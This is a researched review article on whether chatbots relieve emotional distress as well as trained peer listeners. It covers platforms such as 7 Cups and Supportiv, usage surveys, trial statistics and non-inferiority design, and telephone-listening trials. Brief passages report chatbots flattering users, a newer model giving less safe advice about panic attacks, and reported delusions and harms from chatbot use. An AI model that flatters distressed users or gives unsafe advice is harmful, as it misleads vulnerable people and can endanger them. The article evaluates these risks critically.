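# Can chatbots deliver emotional support as effectively as trained human listeners? The evidence from peer-support platforms

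## Listeners, chatbots and the measurement of distress

Emotional support is conversation that helps a person bear a difficult feeling. The supporter pays attention and shows understanding, but does not diagnose or treat. Friends and relatives give most of it. Online peer-support platforms offer it between strangers. A person in distress writes to a volunteer or to other users, usually under a pseudonym and for free. Chatbots now answer the same kind of message at any hour. How well they relieve distress compared with volunteers depends on who the volunteers are, which chatbot replies and how researchers measure relief, and published comparisons differ on all three.

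Support of this kind differs from both psychotherapy and crisis intervention. In psychotherapy, a licensed professional assesses a patient, agrees a goal and follows a method over weeks or months. Crisis intervention has the narrower aim of finding out whether someone is in immediate danger and keeping them safe until the danger passes or emergency help arrives. It differs from everyday support in its task, since volunteers can do both. Crisis Text Line (2026), a text-message service, has trained more than 125,000 volunteers for crisis work in the UK, the US, Canada and Ireland.

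7 Cups, the largest listener platform, requires users to tick a box confirming that they are not in a crisis before a chat begins. Baumel and Schueller (2016), in *Adjusting an Available Online Peer Support Platform*, asked five clinicians how 7 Cups might supplement treatment for depression and anxiety around childbirth. The clinicians wanted patients to understand that listening is not psychotherapy and that listeners cannot handle emergencies. The resulting guidelines ruled out referring anyone with suicidal or homicidal intent, psychotic or manic symptoms, or a need for hospital care. Evidence from such platforms therefore applies mainly to people with less severe problems, although someone in danger could still tick the box and start a chat.

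### Who or what replies

A trained listener is a volunteer or lay worker who has completed a course in supportive conversation. The initial training at 7 Cups takes about an hour, according to its founder, the psychologist Glen Moriarty, in the Stanford Impact Labs interview *What Would It Take to Provide Evidence-Based Emotional Support at Scale?* An untrained peer has taken no such course and relies on personal experience. Moriarty gives the example of someone whose mother died of cancer helping a person whose mother is now dying of it.

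The same listener can have training and personal experience, and recipients may want both. Baumel and Schueller had nine patients try a session with listeners who had taken extra training on mood disorders around childbirth. Most of the nine were interested in support from first-time mothers or from women who had once had such a disorder. A professional is a therapist, social worker, psychologist or psychiatrist. Some studies compare chatbots with professionals, and their results do not apply to a volunteer with an hour's training.

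Chatbots vary at least as much. A scripted chatbot uses rules to select from replies and exercises that its makers wrote in advance. A general chatbot, such as ChatGPT, is a large language model that composes each reply and follows no therapeutic programme. A specialised chatbot is also a language model, but its developers have instructed or further trained it to follow a method of support or therapy. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) describes a shift in emotional support from narrow, rule-based scripts to open-ended conversation, so older trials tend to test a kind of program that fewer people now mean by "chatbot".

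In their review of 58 sources, *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) instead sort the programs by purpose into therapeutic chatbots, companion systems built for an ongoing relationship, and general assistants that people turn to for comfort. They keep the evidence for each separate because a fall in symptoms after a structured therapeutic program is weak evidence that an open-ended companion would have the same effect. The two classifications do not match one to one. A therapeutic chatbot may be scripted or specialised, and a companion is usually a general chatbot with a name and a personality.

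An invented example shows the differences. A student writes late at night that she has failed a resit, has not told her parents and cannot sleep. A trained listener might answer: "That sounds like a lot to hold on your own. What has it been like, keeping it from them?" A scripted chatbot might answer: "I'm sorry you're feeling anxious. Would you like to try a two-minute breathing exercise?", with yes and no buttons. A general chatbot might write: "Failing after all that work hurts, and hiding it probably makes the nights worse. Your tutor can tell you what your options are, and I can help you plan what to say to your parents. Shall we start there, or would you rather just talk?" The listener holds back advice, the scripted chatbot offers an exercise that would suit almost any anxious user, and the general chatbot combines sympathy, advice and an offer of practical help, then asks what she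 would prefer. With suitable instructions, a specialised chatbot could produce the listener's reply word for word, so it matters a great deal which program a study tested.

### How the platforms work

Users of 7 Cups choose from a list of available listeners. According to Baumel and Schueller, the list shows each listener's country, age, preferred topics, number of past chats and average ratings from earlier users on a five-point scale. The user and listener then chat live and in private under anonymous usernames. Listeners can earn a "verified" badge by handling a test chat with another listener well. In a statement reproduced in the Mozilla Foundation's *7 Cups*, the company says it generally does not monitor transcripts but may review some for quality, safety or misuse.

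Moriarty reports 564,000 listeners, in 189 countries and 140 languages, alongside 80 therapists. The 7 Cups app-store listing gives a lower figure, over 450,000, that also includes therapists and social workers. Both numbers come from the company, and neither has a clear date or measures how many listeners are active in a given month, so they are best read as a rough count of people who have signed up. Many listeners began as users. In the early months, demand exceeded the supply of listeners until the company put a banner above the chat suggesting that helping others is a good way to help oneself, and some of the people receiving support volunteered to give it.

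Koko replaces live conversation with short posts. A user describes a situation and a bleak thought about it, and other users reply in a few sentences, often suggesting a kinder way to see the same facts. Most of those who reply are peers who have had brief guidance or none. Users don't have to be online at the same time, so one post can draw several replies, but the person who wrote it gets little of the back-and-forth in which a listener checks whether they have understood.

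Togetherall, called Big White Wall until 2020, is an anonymous community where members post and comment while clinically trained moderators watch for risk. Many members get access through a university, an employer or a health service. TalkLife is a similar community, but is an open app with moderators and automated filters. On both, support comes mainly from untrained peers. A trial of such a community tests the whole environment, including reading other people's posts, so it cannot isolate what one good listener contributes.

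Supportiv puts people in small live groups. *Role of Synchronous, Moderated, and Anonymous Peer Support Chats* (Dana, Nagra and Kilby, 2024), written by three employees of the company, describes the process. A new user answers one question, "What's your struggle?", and within 30 seconds software matches them with a trained human moderator and, if any are online, others with a similar problem, in groups of no more than five. The moderator asks open questions, reflects back what people write, shares resources, removes anyone who behaves badly and directs users in crisis to professional services. Dana and colleagues cite earlier research in which a moderator's presence cut harmful or toxic messages from 5.2% of the total to 1%. At 7 Cups, software also helps with the support itself, since listeners who get stuck can ask an AI tool for a suggested reply.

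### How many people turn to chatbots

Estimates of the share of adults who use chatbots for emotional support run from a tenth to more than half, and much of the spread comes from how the surveys define support and whom they sample. The lowest estimate comes from a strong sample. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026, and one in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support. About half of adults used chatbots at all, so this is roughly one in five chatbot users. Use for emotional support falls sharply with age. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* reports it among 20% of those aged 18 to 29, 13% of those aged 30 to 49, 4% of those aged 50 to 64 and 2% of those 65 and over.

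Estimates of how many people use AI for support are higher when surveys define that use more broadly. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) found that 27% of US adults used AI for "social, emotional and personal purposes", though it sampled only internet users. Half of that 27% agreed that they talk through personal problems or feelings with AI. They make up 13% or 14% of the sample, which is close to Pew's figure. Other researchers count only people who already use AI. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports on a study in which nearly a third of adult users had sought emotional support, coping advice or other mental health help from AI, as had almost half of users with severe psychological distress.

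British figures disagree more sharply. In the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, 33% of 2,028 UK participants had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026), in *From Chatbots to Confidants*, put the UK share at 59%, the highest of seven countries. Spain was at 49%, and France, Germany and the Netherlands were at about 20%. They recruited from a commercial online panel and counted "personal reflection" as support, so 59% probably overstates the share of people who sought what most would call help.

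Their questions about motive are more useful. Among users, 49% wanted to manage stress and anxiety, 41% to process emotions and 18% to relieve loneliness, while 45% used the chatbot partly out of curiosity. The benefits they rated highest were round-the-clock availability, low cost and being able to speak without fear of human judgement. These are large advantages over therapy, but 7 Cups is also free, anonymous and open all night, so the chatbot's advantage over it is mostly that no human reads the message.

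Chatbots are widely used, but US adults are more often pessimistic than optimistic about their effects on lonely or depressed users. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that 39% thought chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness, while 19% thought they do more to help. For depression, the split was 36% to 17%. Adults under 30, the heaviest users, were the most pessimistic about using chatbots for loneliness, at 49% to 23%.

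RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had sought advice or help from a chatbot when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. That is about the same as the share who had received professional counselling (19.8%). Of those who had used chatbots this way, 92% called the advice somewhat or very helpful. The researchers caution that chatbots tend to flatter users, which may explain the ratings better than the quality of the advice does.

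### From satisfaction to measured relief

A person can enjoy a conversation but feel no better the following week. Trials therefore measure distress with standard questionnaires, which people fill in before and after the support. Four questionnaires are common in this field, and a higher score is worse on all of them.

| Questionnaire | What it measures | Items | Period covered | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
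| PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) | Depression | 9 | Past two weeks | 0–27 |
| GAD-7 (Generalised Anxiety Disorder scale) | Anxiety | 7 | Past two weeks | 0–21 |
| Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale | Depression around childbirth | 10 | Past seven days | 0–30 |
| UCLA Loneliness Scale | Loneliness | 20 | No fixed period | 20–80 |

A score of 10 on the PHQ-9 or the GAD-7 is the usual threshold for moderate symptoms. On the Edinburgh scale, clinicians set the threshold for a closer look somewhere between 10 and 13. These thresholds are for screening, and a diagnosis requires an interview. The UCLA scale has a three-item version that runs from 3 to 9, so a two-point drop means very different things depending on which version a study used.

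The PHQ-9 asks about the past two weeks, so someone who fills it in an hour after a chat is describing a period that came almost entirely before the chat. Studies of a single conversation need a measure that responds faster, typically one rating of mood or stress just before and just after. Dana and colleagues had GPT-4, a language model, score users' messages for loneliness and optimism throughout each chat instead of using a questionnaire. This tracks how people write from minute to minute, which may not match how they would say they feel.

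Distress scores can fall even when the support did not work, because people look for help when they feel worst and many would have improved anyway. Researchers account for this by randomly assigning people to the support or to something else, called the comparator. The groups then start out alike on average, and natural recovery affects both.

In an invented example, 100 people with an average PHQ-9 score of 14 are randomly assigned, 50 to a trained listener and 50 to a waiting list. Four weeks later, the listener group averages 10 and the waiting list 12. Since the waiting list improved by two points without listeners, only two of the listener group's four points of improvement can be credited to them. If scores within each group have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 5, the effect size d is (12 − 10) ÷ 5 = 0.4, between small and medium by the usual labels. If scores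 are also normally distributed, about 66% of the listener group would be doing better than the average person on the waiting list. With 50 people in each group, the estimate is imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the two-point difference runs from almost zero to almost four.

If another 50 people used a chatbot and also averaged 10, the same scores would give the chatbot an effect size of 0.4 against the waiting list and zero against the listeners. The difference in average scores between the chatbot and listener groups would still be uncertain by about two points either way, so the result would not establish that the two are equally good. That would require a non-inferiority test with a margin fixed in advance.

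Effect sizes from separate trials are hard to rank for the same reason. Baumel and Schueller cite a trial of a computerised therapy programme for postnatal depression with a d of 0.87 for depression and 0.59 for anxiety, against usual care. The same programme might have looked better against a waiting list, because people on the list receive nothing and may put off helping themselves if they know they are waiting. A diary task gives the control group something to do, and a human listener is a harder comparison than either. An effect size of 0.6 for a chatbot against a waiting list therefore does not show that it works better than listeners with an effect size of 0.3 against a diary task.

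## What it would mean for a chatbot to be as effective

A claim that a chatbot is as effective as human listeners must specify the chatbot, the listeners, the users, the measure, how long afterwards the comparison takes place and how large a shortfall is too small to matter. For example, the claim could be that adults with mild or moderate distress who knowingly talk to a particular chatbot score, four weeks later, less than one PHQ-9 point worse on average than similar adults who talk to volunteers with an hour's training. Even if a study confirmed this, the chatbot might not match volunteers with three months' training, or help as much with loneliness.

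### Superior, equivalent or non-inferior

Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, distinguishes three kinds of trial. A superiority trial tests whether one option is better than another. An equivalence trial tests whether any difference, in either direction, is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. A non-inferiority trial tests only whether the new option is worse by more than the margin, with no limit on how much better it can be. Chatbots are cheap and always available, so non-inferiority is usually the relevant test. *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov* defines the margin as the loss of effectiveness that people would accept in return for such advantages.

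Researchers use the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups to answer all three questions. The table applies a margin of one PHQ-9 point to five invented results. A positive number means chatbot users ended up with worse scores than people who had a listener.

| 95% interval (chatbot minus listeners) | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| −1.8 to −0.2 | The chatbot is superior, and so also non-inferior |
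| −0.5 to +0.8 | The two are equivalent |
| −2.0 to +0.8 | The chatbot is non-inferior, and may be a good deal better |
| +0.2 to +0.8 | The chatbot is worse, but by too little to matter, so it is still non-inferior |
| −1.5 to +1.5 | Nothing; the trial is inconclusive |

People most often misread the inconclusive result. Zero lies inside the interval, so the difference is not statistically significant, but the chatbot could still be a point and a half worse. Authors often write that the groups did not differ in such cases. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* describes a non-significant result as an absence of evidence for a difference, which does not show that no difference exists.

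Small studies are especially likely to miss a real difference. With 30 people in each group and a standard deviation of 5 points, the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.5 points either side of the observed difference. If listeners lowered PHQ-9 scores by two points and the chatbot had no effect, a study of that size would detect the difference only about one time in three. *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared a specialised chatbot with trained student counsellors, but with 30 people per group, the trial was too small to show that the two were equally good.

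In *Comparison of an AI Chatbot With a Nurse Hotline*, Chen, Lam and colleagues (2025) called their chatbot "comparable" to the nurses because scores did not differ significantly. Their averages imply an interval for the difference in depression scores from about 2.4 points in the chatbot's favour to 0.9 in the nurses', which would just meet a one-point margin. However, they did not report setting a margin in advance, and all 21 people who dropped out came from the 62 assigned to the nurses, so the remaining groups may not have been alike.

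### How many people a fair test needs

The size of a non-inferiority trial follows from its margin. Call the margin m, measured in standard deviations like an effect size, and let n be the number of people in each group. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of √(2/n). A two-sided 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard errors beyond the observed difference. The observed difference also varies by luck, and a further 0.84 standard errors of room lets the interval clear the margin in 80% of trials if the two options are truly equal. (This 80% is the trial's power.) Setting m equal to (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n) and solving for n gives:

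n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ m²

Each group needs about 392 people for a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, or about 63 for a margin of 0.5. If the standard deviation is 5 points on the PHQ-9, a margin of 0.2 is one point. A standard deviation of 5 is realistic, since *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) reported one of 5.16 among 977 distressed students.

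Even 392 people per group is a low estimate, because it assumes that nobody drops out and that the chatbot is exactly as good as the listeners. If the chatbot is half a point worse, only half the margin is left and each group needs about 1,568 people. Axelsson describes 90% power as a common recommendation for such trials. Under the original assumptions, that would take about 525 people per group. Showing equivalence with 80% power would take about the same number, because the confidence interval has to fall within the margin on both sides.

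A wider margin lets a trial enroll fewer people but can make the result meaningless. *Web-based Therapy Plus Support by a Coach in Depressed Patients* used three PHQ-9 points as the smallest difference that matters to patients and needed only 30 people per group to detect it. A three-point non-inferiority margin would exceed the two-point benefit that listeners provide in the example above, so a chatbot with no effect could be judged non-inferior.

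Axelsson reports that a widely used safeguard against this is to set the margin at no more than half the lower end of the interval for the established option's effect over a minimal comparator, such as a waiting list. If listeners had an effect size of 0.4 with an interval from 0.2 to 0.6, the margin could be at most 0.1, and the trial would again need about 1,568 people per group. Dunn, Copas and Brocklehurst (2018), in *Superiority and non-inferiority*, object to deriving margins this way when the aim is to guide public health decisions. They would ask patients and clinicians what difference matters, then judge the result by its interval instead of by whether it passed the test. They describe two HIV trials that found similar small differences between drug regimens. The team running the superiority trial backed the old drugs, while the team running the non-inferiority trial called the new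 regimen an acceptable alternative.

When a trial finds no significant difference, the confidence interval shows how much worse the chatbot could plausibly be. Three months after their trial ended, Shoshani and colleagues found no significant difference in depression between users of Kai, a therapeutic chatbot, and students who had attended group therapy. The interval ran from 1.9 points in Kai's favour to 0.2 in the therapy's, so it excluded a one-point shortfall for Kai, although about a third of the students had dropped out by then. But a difference too small for any one patient to notice may still be a large part of the benefit listeners provide. If listeners lower PHQ-9 scores by two points, for example, a chatbot that falls half a point short loses a quarter of that benefit.

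Matching human support also means little if that support does not work. Axelsson therefore advises against equivalence and non-inferiority trials unless there is good evidence that the comparator works. In the Kai trial, the chatbot reduced anxiety more than group therapy did, but group therapy did no better than the waiting list, so the comparison showed little more than that the chatbot was better than waiting.

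### Why separate trials cannot be set side by side

Comparing a chatbot's effect size from one trial with a listener's from another avoids the expense of a large head-to-head trial, but it can be very misleading if the trials used different comparison groups. In *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression*, Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2024) pooled 333 trials of therapy for depression. The average effect size was 0.95 in trials that used a waiting list and 0.63 in trials that used usual care, meaning whatever treatment people would ordinarily get. They found few signs that patients in therapy improved more in one set of trials than in the other, but the comparison groups clearly differed. People on waiting lists improved by 0.37 standard deviations and people in usual care by 0.64.

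Suppose two trials recruit similar people, with a standard deviation of 5, and their comparison groups improve by those typical amounts. In one, chatbot users improve by 5 points and the waiting list by 1.85, which gives an effect size of 3.15 ÷ 5 = 0.63. In the other, people who talk to a listener improve by 6 points and the usual-care group by 3.2, which gives 2.8 ÷ 5 = 0.56. The chatbot has the larger effect size, even though the people who talk to listeners improve by one point more.

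The gap can be even wider for digital programmes. *Is computerised CBT really helpful for adult depression?* reports an effect of 0.63 for computer-delivered cognitive behavioural therapy compared with a waiting list and 0.23 compared with usual care.

Claims that chatbots are as effective as human therapists often rest on trials that compared chatbots with something else. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes a trial that compared 106 users of Therabot, a specialised chatbot, with 104 people who had no access to it. The senior author called the results comparable to those of outpatient cognitive therapy, which the trial did not include. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* summarises a review of 18 trials. The reviewers judged chatbots' effect on depression (an effect size of 0.26) to be similar to that of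 face-to-face therapy, but the trials mainly compared chatbots with books, waiting lists, information and usual care.

Indirect comparison can work if researchers have tested both options against the same comparator in similar people. The method, called network meta-analysis, subtracts one effect from the other. *Comparative Efficacy of Seven Psychotherapeutic Interventions for Patients with Depression* used it and found that most of the therapies differed little from one another, although their effects ranged from 0.29 to 0.92 depending on the therapy and the comparator. Indirect comparison is less precise because it combines the uncertainty of both trials. Two trials against a waiting list, each with 50 people per group, would estimate the difference between chatbot and listeners to within about 0.55 either way, compared with 0.39 for a single head-to-head trial with groups of the same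 size.

### Benefit per conversation and per person seeking help

A chatbot could do less good than a listener in each conversation and still do more good overall by reaching more people. Suppose 100 people look for support one night. Listeners are free for 50 of them, who each improve by 2 points on a mood scale, and the other 50 give up. If a chatbot were offered instead, ten people would not want to talk to a machine, and the other 90 would each improve by 1.5 points. The average improvement across all 100 people would be 1.35 points with the chatbot, compared with 1 point with the listeners.

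Trials usually guarantee everyone a place, so we learn little from them about people who would otherwise have found nobody. Huang and colleagues also limited their chatbot to two scheduled hours a week, the same hours that the counsellors offered. This limit makes the conversations easier to compare but removes one of the chatbot's main advantages. Kai, by contrast, was available at all hours, while the therapy groups met weekly. In HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes*, Shoshani, who is also chief psychologist at Kai's maker, suggests that constant access helped because anxiety often peaks late at night or before an exam. If so, the trial measured the effect of the whole service, including its constant availability, and one conversation with Kai may not help as much as one group session.

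A chatbot's availability matters more when human help is harder to reach. Dartmouth researchers estimate that there are 1,600 Americans with depression or anxiety for every available provider, so for many patients the alternative to a chatbot is no care at all. People can reach peer-support platforms such as Supportiv much more quickly, so a chatbot's advantage per person should be smaller over volunteers than over therapists.

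Not everyone who could use a chatbot wants to. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* describes a trial of the chatbot Wysa among people waiting for therapy on England's National Health Service. Only 99 of the 625 people invited agreed to join, although some may have been refusing the research and not the app. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that people rated a chatbot's support above a human's only if they had asked for a chatbot. Results from willing users may therefore overstate what a platform would achieve by sending everyone to a chatbot when its listeners are busy. A direct test would randomly assign people at the moment they seek help, then follow up all of them, including those who left before anyone replied.

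### Results for models that have been replaced

Huang and colleagues tested a chatbot that ran on a version of GPT-3.5 available in October 2023. By the time they published their results in May 2026, OpenAI's free service used the company's fifth generation of models. A company can replace a chatbot's model overnight, so chatbots can change much faster than volunteer training courses, which can stay much the same for years.

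A newer model may be better in one respect and worse in another. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, ran 14 scripted conversations about distress and companionship through three OpenAI models, and an automated judge scored the replies from 1 to 10. Empathy scores were similar for GPT-4o (8.73) and the newer GPT-5-mini (8.83). Crisis recognition rose from 8.41 to 9.20, but the safety of advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28. In a conversation about panic attacks, the safety score fell from 9.68 to 7.64. Because these scores are for replies to scripts, they cannot show whether real users would have felt better or worse. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) found less worrying behaviour in newer versions of most model families, but not in xAI's Grok.

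A model can also change without getting a new name. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), a study of political questions, found that Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral answers on five days in the week before its successor's release. If a similar shift happened during a trial of emotional support, participants in the same group would in effect receive different chatbots. Most published studies don't give readers enough detail to identify even the basic version. *Development, system design, safety, and performance metrics of a conversational agent* cites a review of 137 studies, 99.3% of which tested proprietary models without providing that detail.

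Results from older chatbots, good or bad, therefore cannot be assumed to hold for current ones. Researchers can repeat the test with newer models, as Shi and colleagues did when they ran the same five-minute conversation experiment with GPT-4o and then with Claude Opus 4.6. This is practical for a short experiment but much less practical for a four-week trial with 784 participants, so evidence about how chatbots' messages come across will usually be more current than evidence about whether chatbots relieve distress.

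### The argument for parity

People who argue for chatbots usually start with the quality of the messages and conclude that they bring users relief. This argument has six premises, any of which could be false even if the others were true.

| Premise | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots show the skills that listeners learn | Raters who do not know the author score whole conversations at least as highly as trained listeners' | Chatbots rush to advice, ask few open questions or lose the thread |
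| 2. Recipients judge chatbots' messages at least as supportive | People in distress rate replies to their own problems at least as highly as listeners' replies | Only onlookers prefer the chatbot, or it beats only untrained writers |
| 3. This survives knowing the source | Ratings hold up under accurate source labels | Ratings fall below those of listeners once people know |
| 4. Such messages lower distress | Chatbot users improve more than a randomly assigned comparison group | Both groups improve equally in a trial large enough to detect a useful difference |
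| 5. The relief lasts | The benefit remains weeks or months later, with few dropouts | The comparison group catches up |
| 6. Serious harm is no more frequent | Large-scale monitoring of both services, with one definition of harm, finds similar rates | Chatbot users come to harm more often |

Evidence that a chatbot writes skilful, supportive messages shows that it is as effective as a trained listener only if such messages bring equal relief whoever or whatever writes them. That assumption may be false. A sympathetic reply can leave the problem untouched, and a clumsy one may comfort someone because another person took the trouble to write it. Measuring relief directly avoids the assumption. If people who know what they are talking to get as much relief from a chatbot as from a trained listener, within a sensible margin, then the chatbot matches the listener on relief even if experts dislike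 its style. Findings about skill, perceived support and the effect of labelling messages as human or AI would still help to explain the result and predict whether the next model would repeat it.

Such a trial has to tell participants truthfully whether they are talking to a human or an AI. Huang and colleagues told both groups that their counsellor was an AI, so their comparison left out any benefit people get from knowing that a human is listening.

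The fourth premise is also too weak, because a chatbot could lower distress but by less than a listener would. To be as effective, it must lower distress by about as much, and any claim about lasting relief needs the same comparison at follow-up. A narrower claim, about helping someone through a bad night, doesn't need the fifth premise.

A platform could accept that a chatbot relieves distress equally well but keep its listeners because it doubts the sixth premise, on safety. A trial of relief is far too small to settle that doubt. If none of 392 chatbot users comes to serious harm, the upper 95% limit on the true rate is roughly 3 ÷ 392, or about 1 in 130. Excluding a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take some 30,000 users with no cases. Collections of harm reports cannot provide the rate either, because nobody knows how many users they come from. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot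 Use* (2026), which analyses 185 reports, calls for studies that follow users forward in time and relate harm to model releases and updates.

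## Whether human listeners reduce distress: the trial evidence

The clearest evidence that human listeners relieve distress comes from a trial in which phone calls from volunteers with an hour's training slightly reduced depression and anxiety over four weeks. Trials of written peer support are more common, but most tested listening in combination with self-help courses or professional moderators. The two largest of these trials lost 45% and 83% of their participants to follow-up.

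### 7 Cups

*Digital Peer-Support Platform (7Cups) as an Adjunct Treatment for Women* (Baumel, Tinkelman and colleagues, 2018) summarises a 2015 study by the psychologist Amit Baumel in which 7 Cups users found the listeners' support helpful. They also thought listeners had some advantages over psychotherapists, because listeners cared without being paid for it and, as peers, could relate more easily to users' difficulties. But everyone in that study already used 7 Cups, so people who had tried it and left disappointed had little chance to take part. The star ratings beside each listener's name have the same weakness, and neither the study nor the ratings can show whether users' distress fell.

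Baumel and colleagues measured distress in mothers diagnosed with postpartum depression at a New York hospital. They enrolled 20 women between December 2015 and May 2017 and analysed 19, because one moved to another state. The women used 7 Cups on top of ordinary care, which included antidepressants for all but one and individual or group therapy for 17 of the 20.

A special page pointed these women to volunteers who were not typical 7 Cups listeners. These volunteers had once had a mood disorder around childbirth themselves, had taken an extra course on the subject and had an average rating of 4.5 stars from more than 20 earlier chats. The women could also talk to other listeners, join group chats, work through self-help steps and play mindfulness recordings. A coach with a master's degree in clinical psychology spent half an hour showing each woman how to use the platform, contacted her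 again a few days later and then sent one or two encouraging texts.

Over 30 days, the median user logged in 12 times and spent 175 minutes on the platform. Chat took up a median of 42% of each woman's time and self-help the rest. Most use was between 6 p.m. and 8 a.m., when the clinicians were unavailable. Of the 17 women who completed the final questionnaire, 15 agreed that 7 Cups had helped them feel better. Their self-rated Edinburgh scale scores fell from 17.3 to 13.5. Anxiety did not change significantly, and women who used the platform more did not improve more.

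Since the women were also in treatment, their scores would probably have fallen anyway. Baumel and colleagues searched the hospital's records for similar patients who had received usual care alone. They used propensity score matching to pair each participant with the non-participant who most resembled her on recorded characteristics, including depression score at intake, diagnosis, age, marital status and ethnicity. Two of the 19 users had no clinician's score at two months, which left 17 pairs.

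After two months, Edinburgh scores recorded by clinicians had fallen by an average of 6.29 points among the 7 Cups users and 3.47 points under usual care. The difference was 2.82 points, an effect size of 0.58. Because the trial included so few women, the 95% interval is wide, running from 0.6 points in favour of usual care to 6.3 points in favour of 7 Cups (effect sizes of about −0.1 to 1.3).

Baumel and colleagues report P = .05 for this difference and call it non-significant. The P value appears to come from a one-sided test, which counts only chance differences that favour 7 Cups. The paper's other P values also fit one-sided tests. The usual two-sided test counts chance differences in both directions, and gives a P value of about .10 for the published test statistic (t = 1.67 with 32 degrees of freedom).

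The women who used 7 Cups had agreed to join a study and meet a coach, so they may have been readier to change than the women in the records. Random assignment would also have dealt with this problem, which the matching could not adjust for. Even a clear difference between the groups would not have shown whether the listeners, the self-help steps or the coach caused it. The paper called for a fully powered trial, which would need only about 47 women per group if the true effect were 0.58. No randomised trial of ordinary 7 Cups listening appears to have followed.

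### Listening by telephone

The cleanest test of listening was a telephone trial in Texas during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Effect of Layperson-Delivered, Empathy-Focused Program of Telephone Calls on Loneliness* (Kahlon, Aksan and colleagues, 2021) reports on 240 clients of a charity that provides home-delivered meals. Their average age was 69, more than half lived alone and all had at least one chronic disease. The researchers randomly assigned half to four weeks of calls and half to no calls.

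The callers were 16 people aged 17 to 23, nearly all undergraduates. In a one-hour video session, they learned to let the other person choose the topic and to ask specific questions about it. They had no script and no training in therapy techniques. Each caller phoned the same six to nine participants throughout, so participants could get to know their caller. Participants received a call on five days of the first week and then chose how many to receive each week, from two to five. Most stayed at five. Calls were meant to last under ten minutes, but some ran longer.

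| Measure (higher is worse) | Calls, before → after | No calls, before → after | Difference afterwards (95% interval) | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness, three-item UCLA scale (3–9) | 6.5 → 5.2 | 6.5 → 6.3 | 1.1 (0.5 to 1.7) | 0.48 |
| Loneliness, De Jong Gierveld scale (0–6) | 2.4 → 2.2 | 2.5 → 2.5 | 0.32 (−0.20 to 0.81) | 0.17 |
| Depression, PHQ-8 (0–24) | 6.3 → 4.8 | 6.2 → 6.3 | 1.5 (0.2 to 2.7) | 0.31 |
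| Anxiety, GAD-7 (0–21) | 5.9 → 4.1 | 5.8 → 6.0 | 1.8 (0.4 to 3.2) | 0.35 |

Depression was measured with the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question on suicidal thoughts. Depression, anxiety and loneliness on the UCLA scale all improved significantly more with the calls than without them, but loneliness on the De Jong Gierveld scale did not. Kahlon and colleagues suggest that the UCLA scale more closely reflects how people feel, while the De Jong Gierveld scale more closely reflects how they think about their relationships. The share of people with at least mild anxiety fell from 50% to 36% among those who received calls and stayed at about half among those who did not.

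This trial avoids most of the usual objections. The support was live and one-to-one, the callers had about as much training as a new 7 Cups listener, and only 14 of the 240 people were missing at the end. But 13 of those 14 were in the group that received calls, and seven people left after the first or second call, so some did not want the calls. The callers also passed 34 concerns, about matters such as safety, food and money, to the charity's staff, who followed up. Some of the relief may have come from that practical help.

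Because the control group received no calls for four weeks, the trial also cannot separate the effect of empathy from that of regular company. Calls five times a week to read out the news might also have helped. The paper mentions an earlier trial in a similar population, in which lay counsellors taught behavioural activation (planning rewarding activities) by video over five weeks and reduced loneliness by about as much. Contact may matter more than technique if such different conversations have similar effects, though the two trials did not share a control group.

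*Reducing Loneliness and Social Isolation Through the HELPeN Telephone-Call Program* (Hernández-López, García-González and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Spain of a much longer programme, with a weekly half-hour call for 36 weeks. The trial randomly assigned 119 people aged 65 or over, all of whom were lonely or had little social support, to the calls or to usual care. The callers were nursing students with 25 hours of training, and they followed a script that combined attentive listening with reminiscence, talk about interests and encouragement to change.

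On the ten-item loneliness scale, higher scores mean less loneliness. Over the nine months, scores rose from 25.8 to 31.1 in the group that received calls and from 27.6 to 29.3 in the control group. Depression scores, on a 15-point scale for older people, fell from 6.5 to 4.3 with the calls and stayed at about 5 without them. This is one of the few trials with any evidence of lasting relief, as both improvements were still present three months after the calls ended.

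The size of these gains is doubtful because the people who received calls began lonelier and more depressed than the other group, so they had more room to improve and were more likely to move back towards the average even without the calls. Three months after the calls ended, the groups differed by 2.5 points on loneliness and about one point on depression, much less than the changes within the call group. The analysis also covered only 85 of the 119 people. Participants could be removed for not answering the calls, so the 42 who remained in the call group were probably those who liked the calls best.

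### Written support from peers

Two large trials have tested Big White Wall, now called Togetherall. In both, participants could use the whole site, which had members' posts, courses based on cognitive behavioural therapy, and a shared "wall" for drawings and short texts. Moderators replied to posts that other members had not answered.

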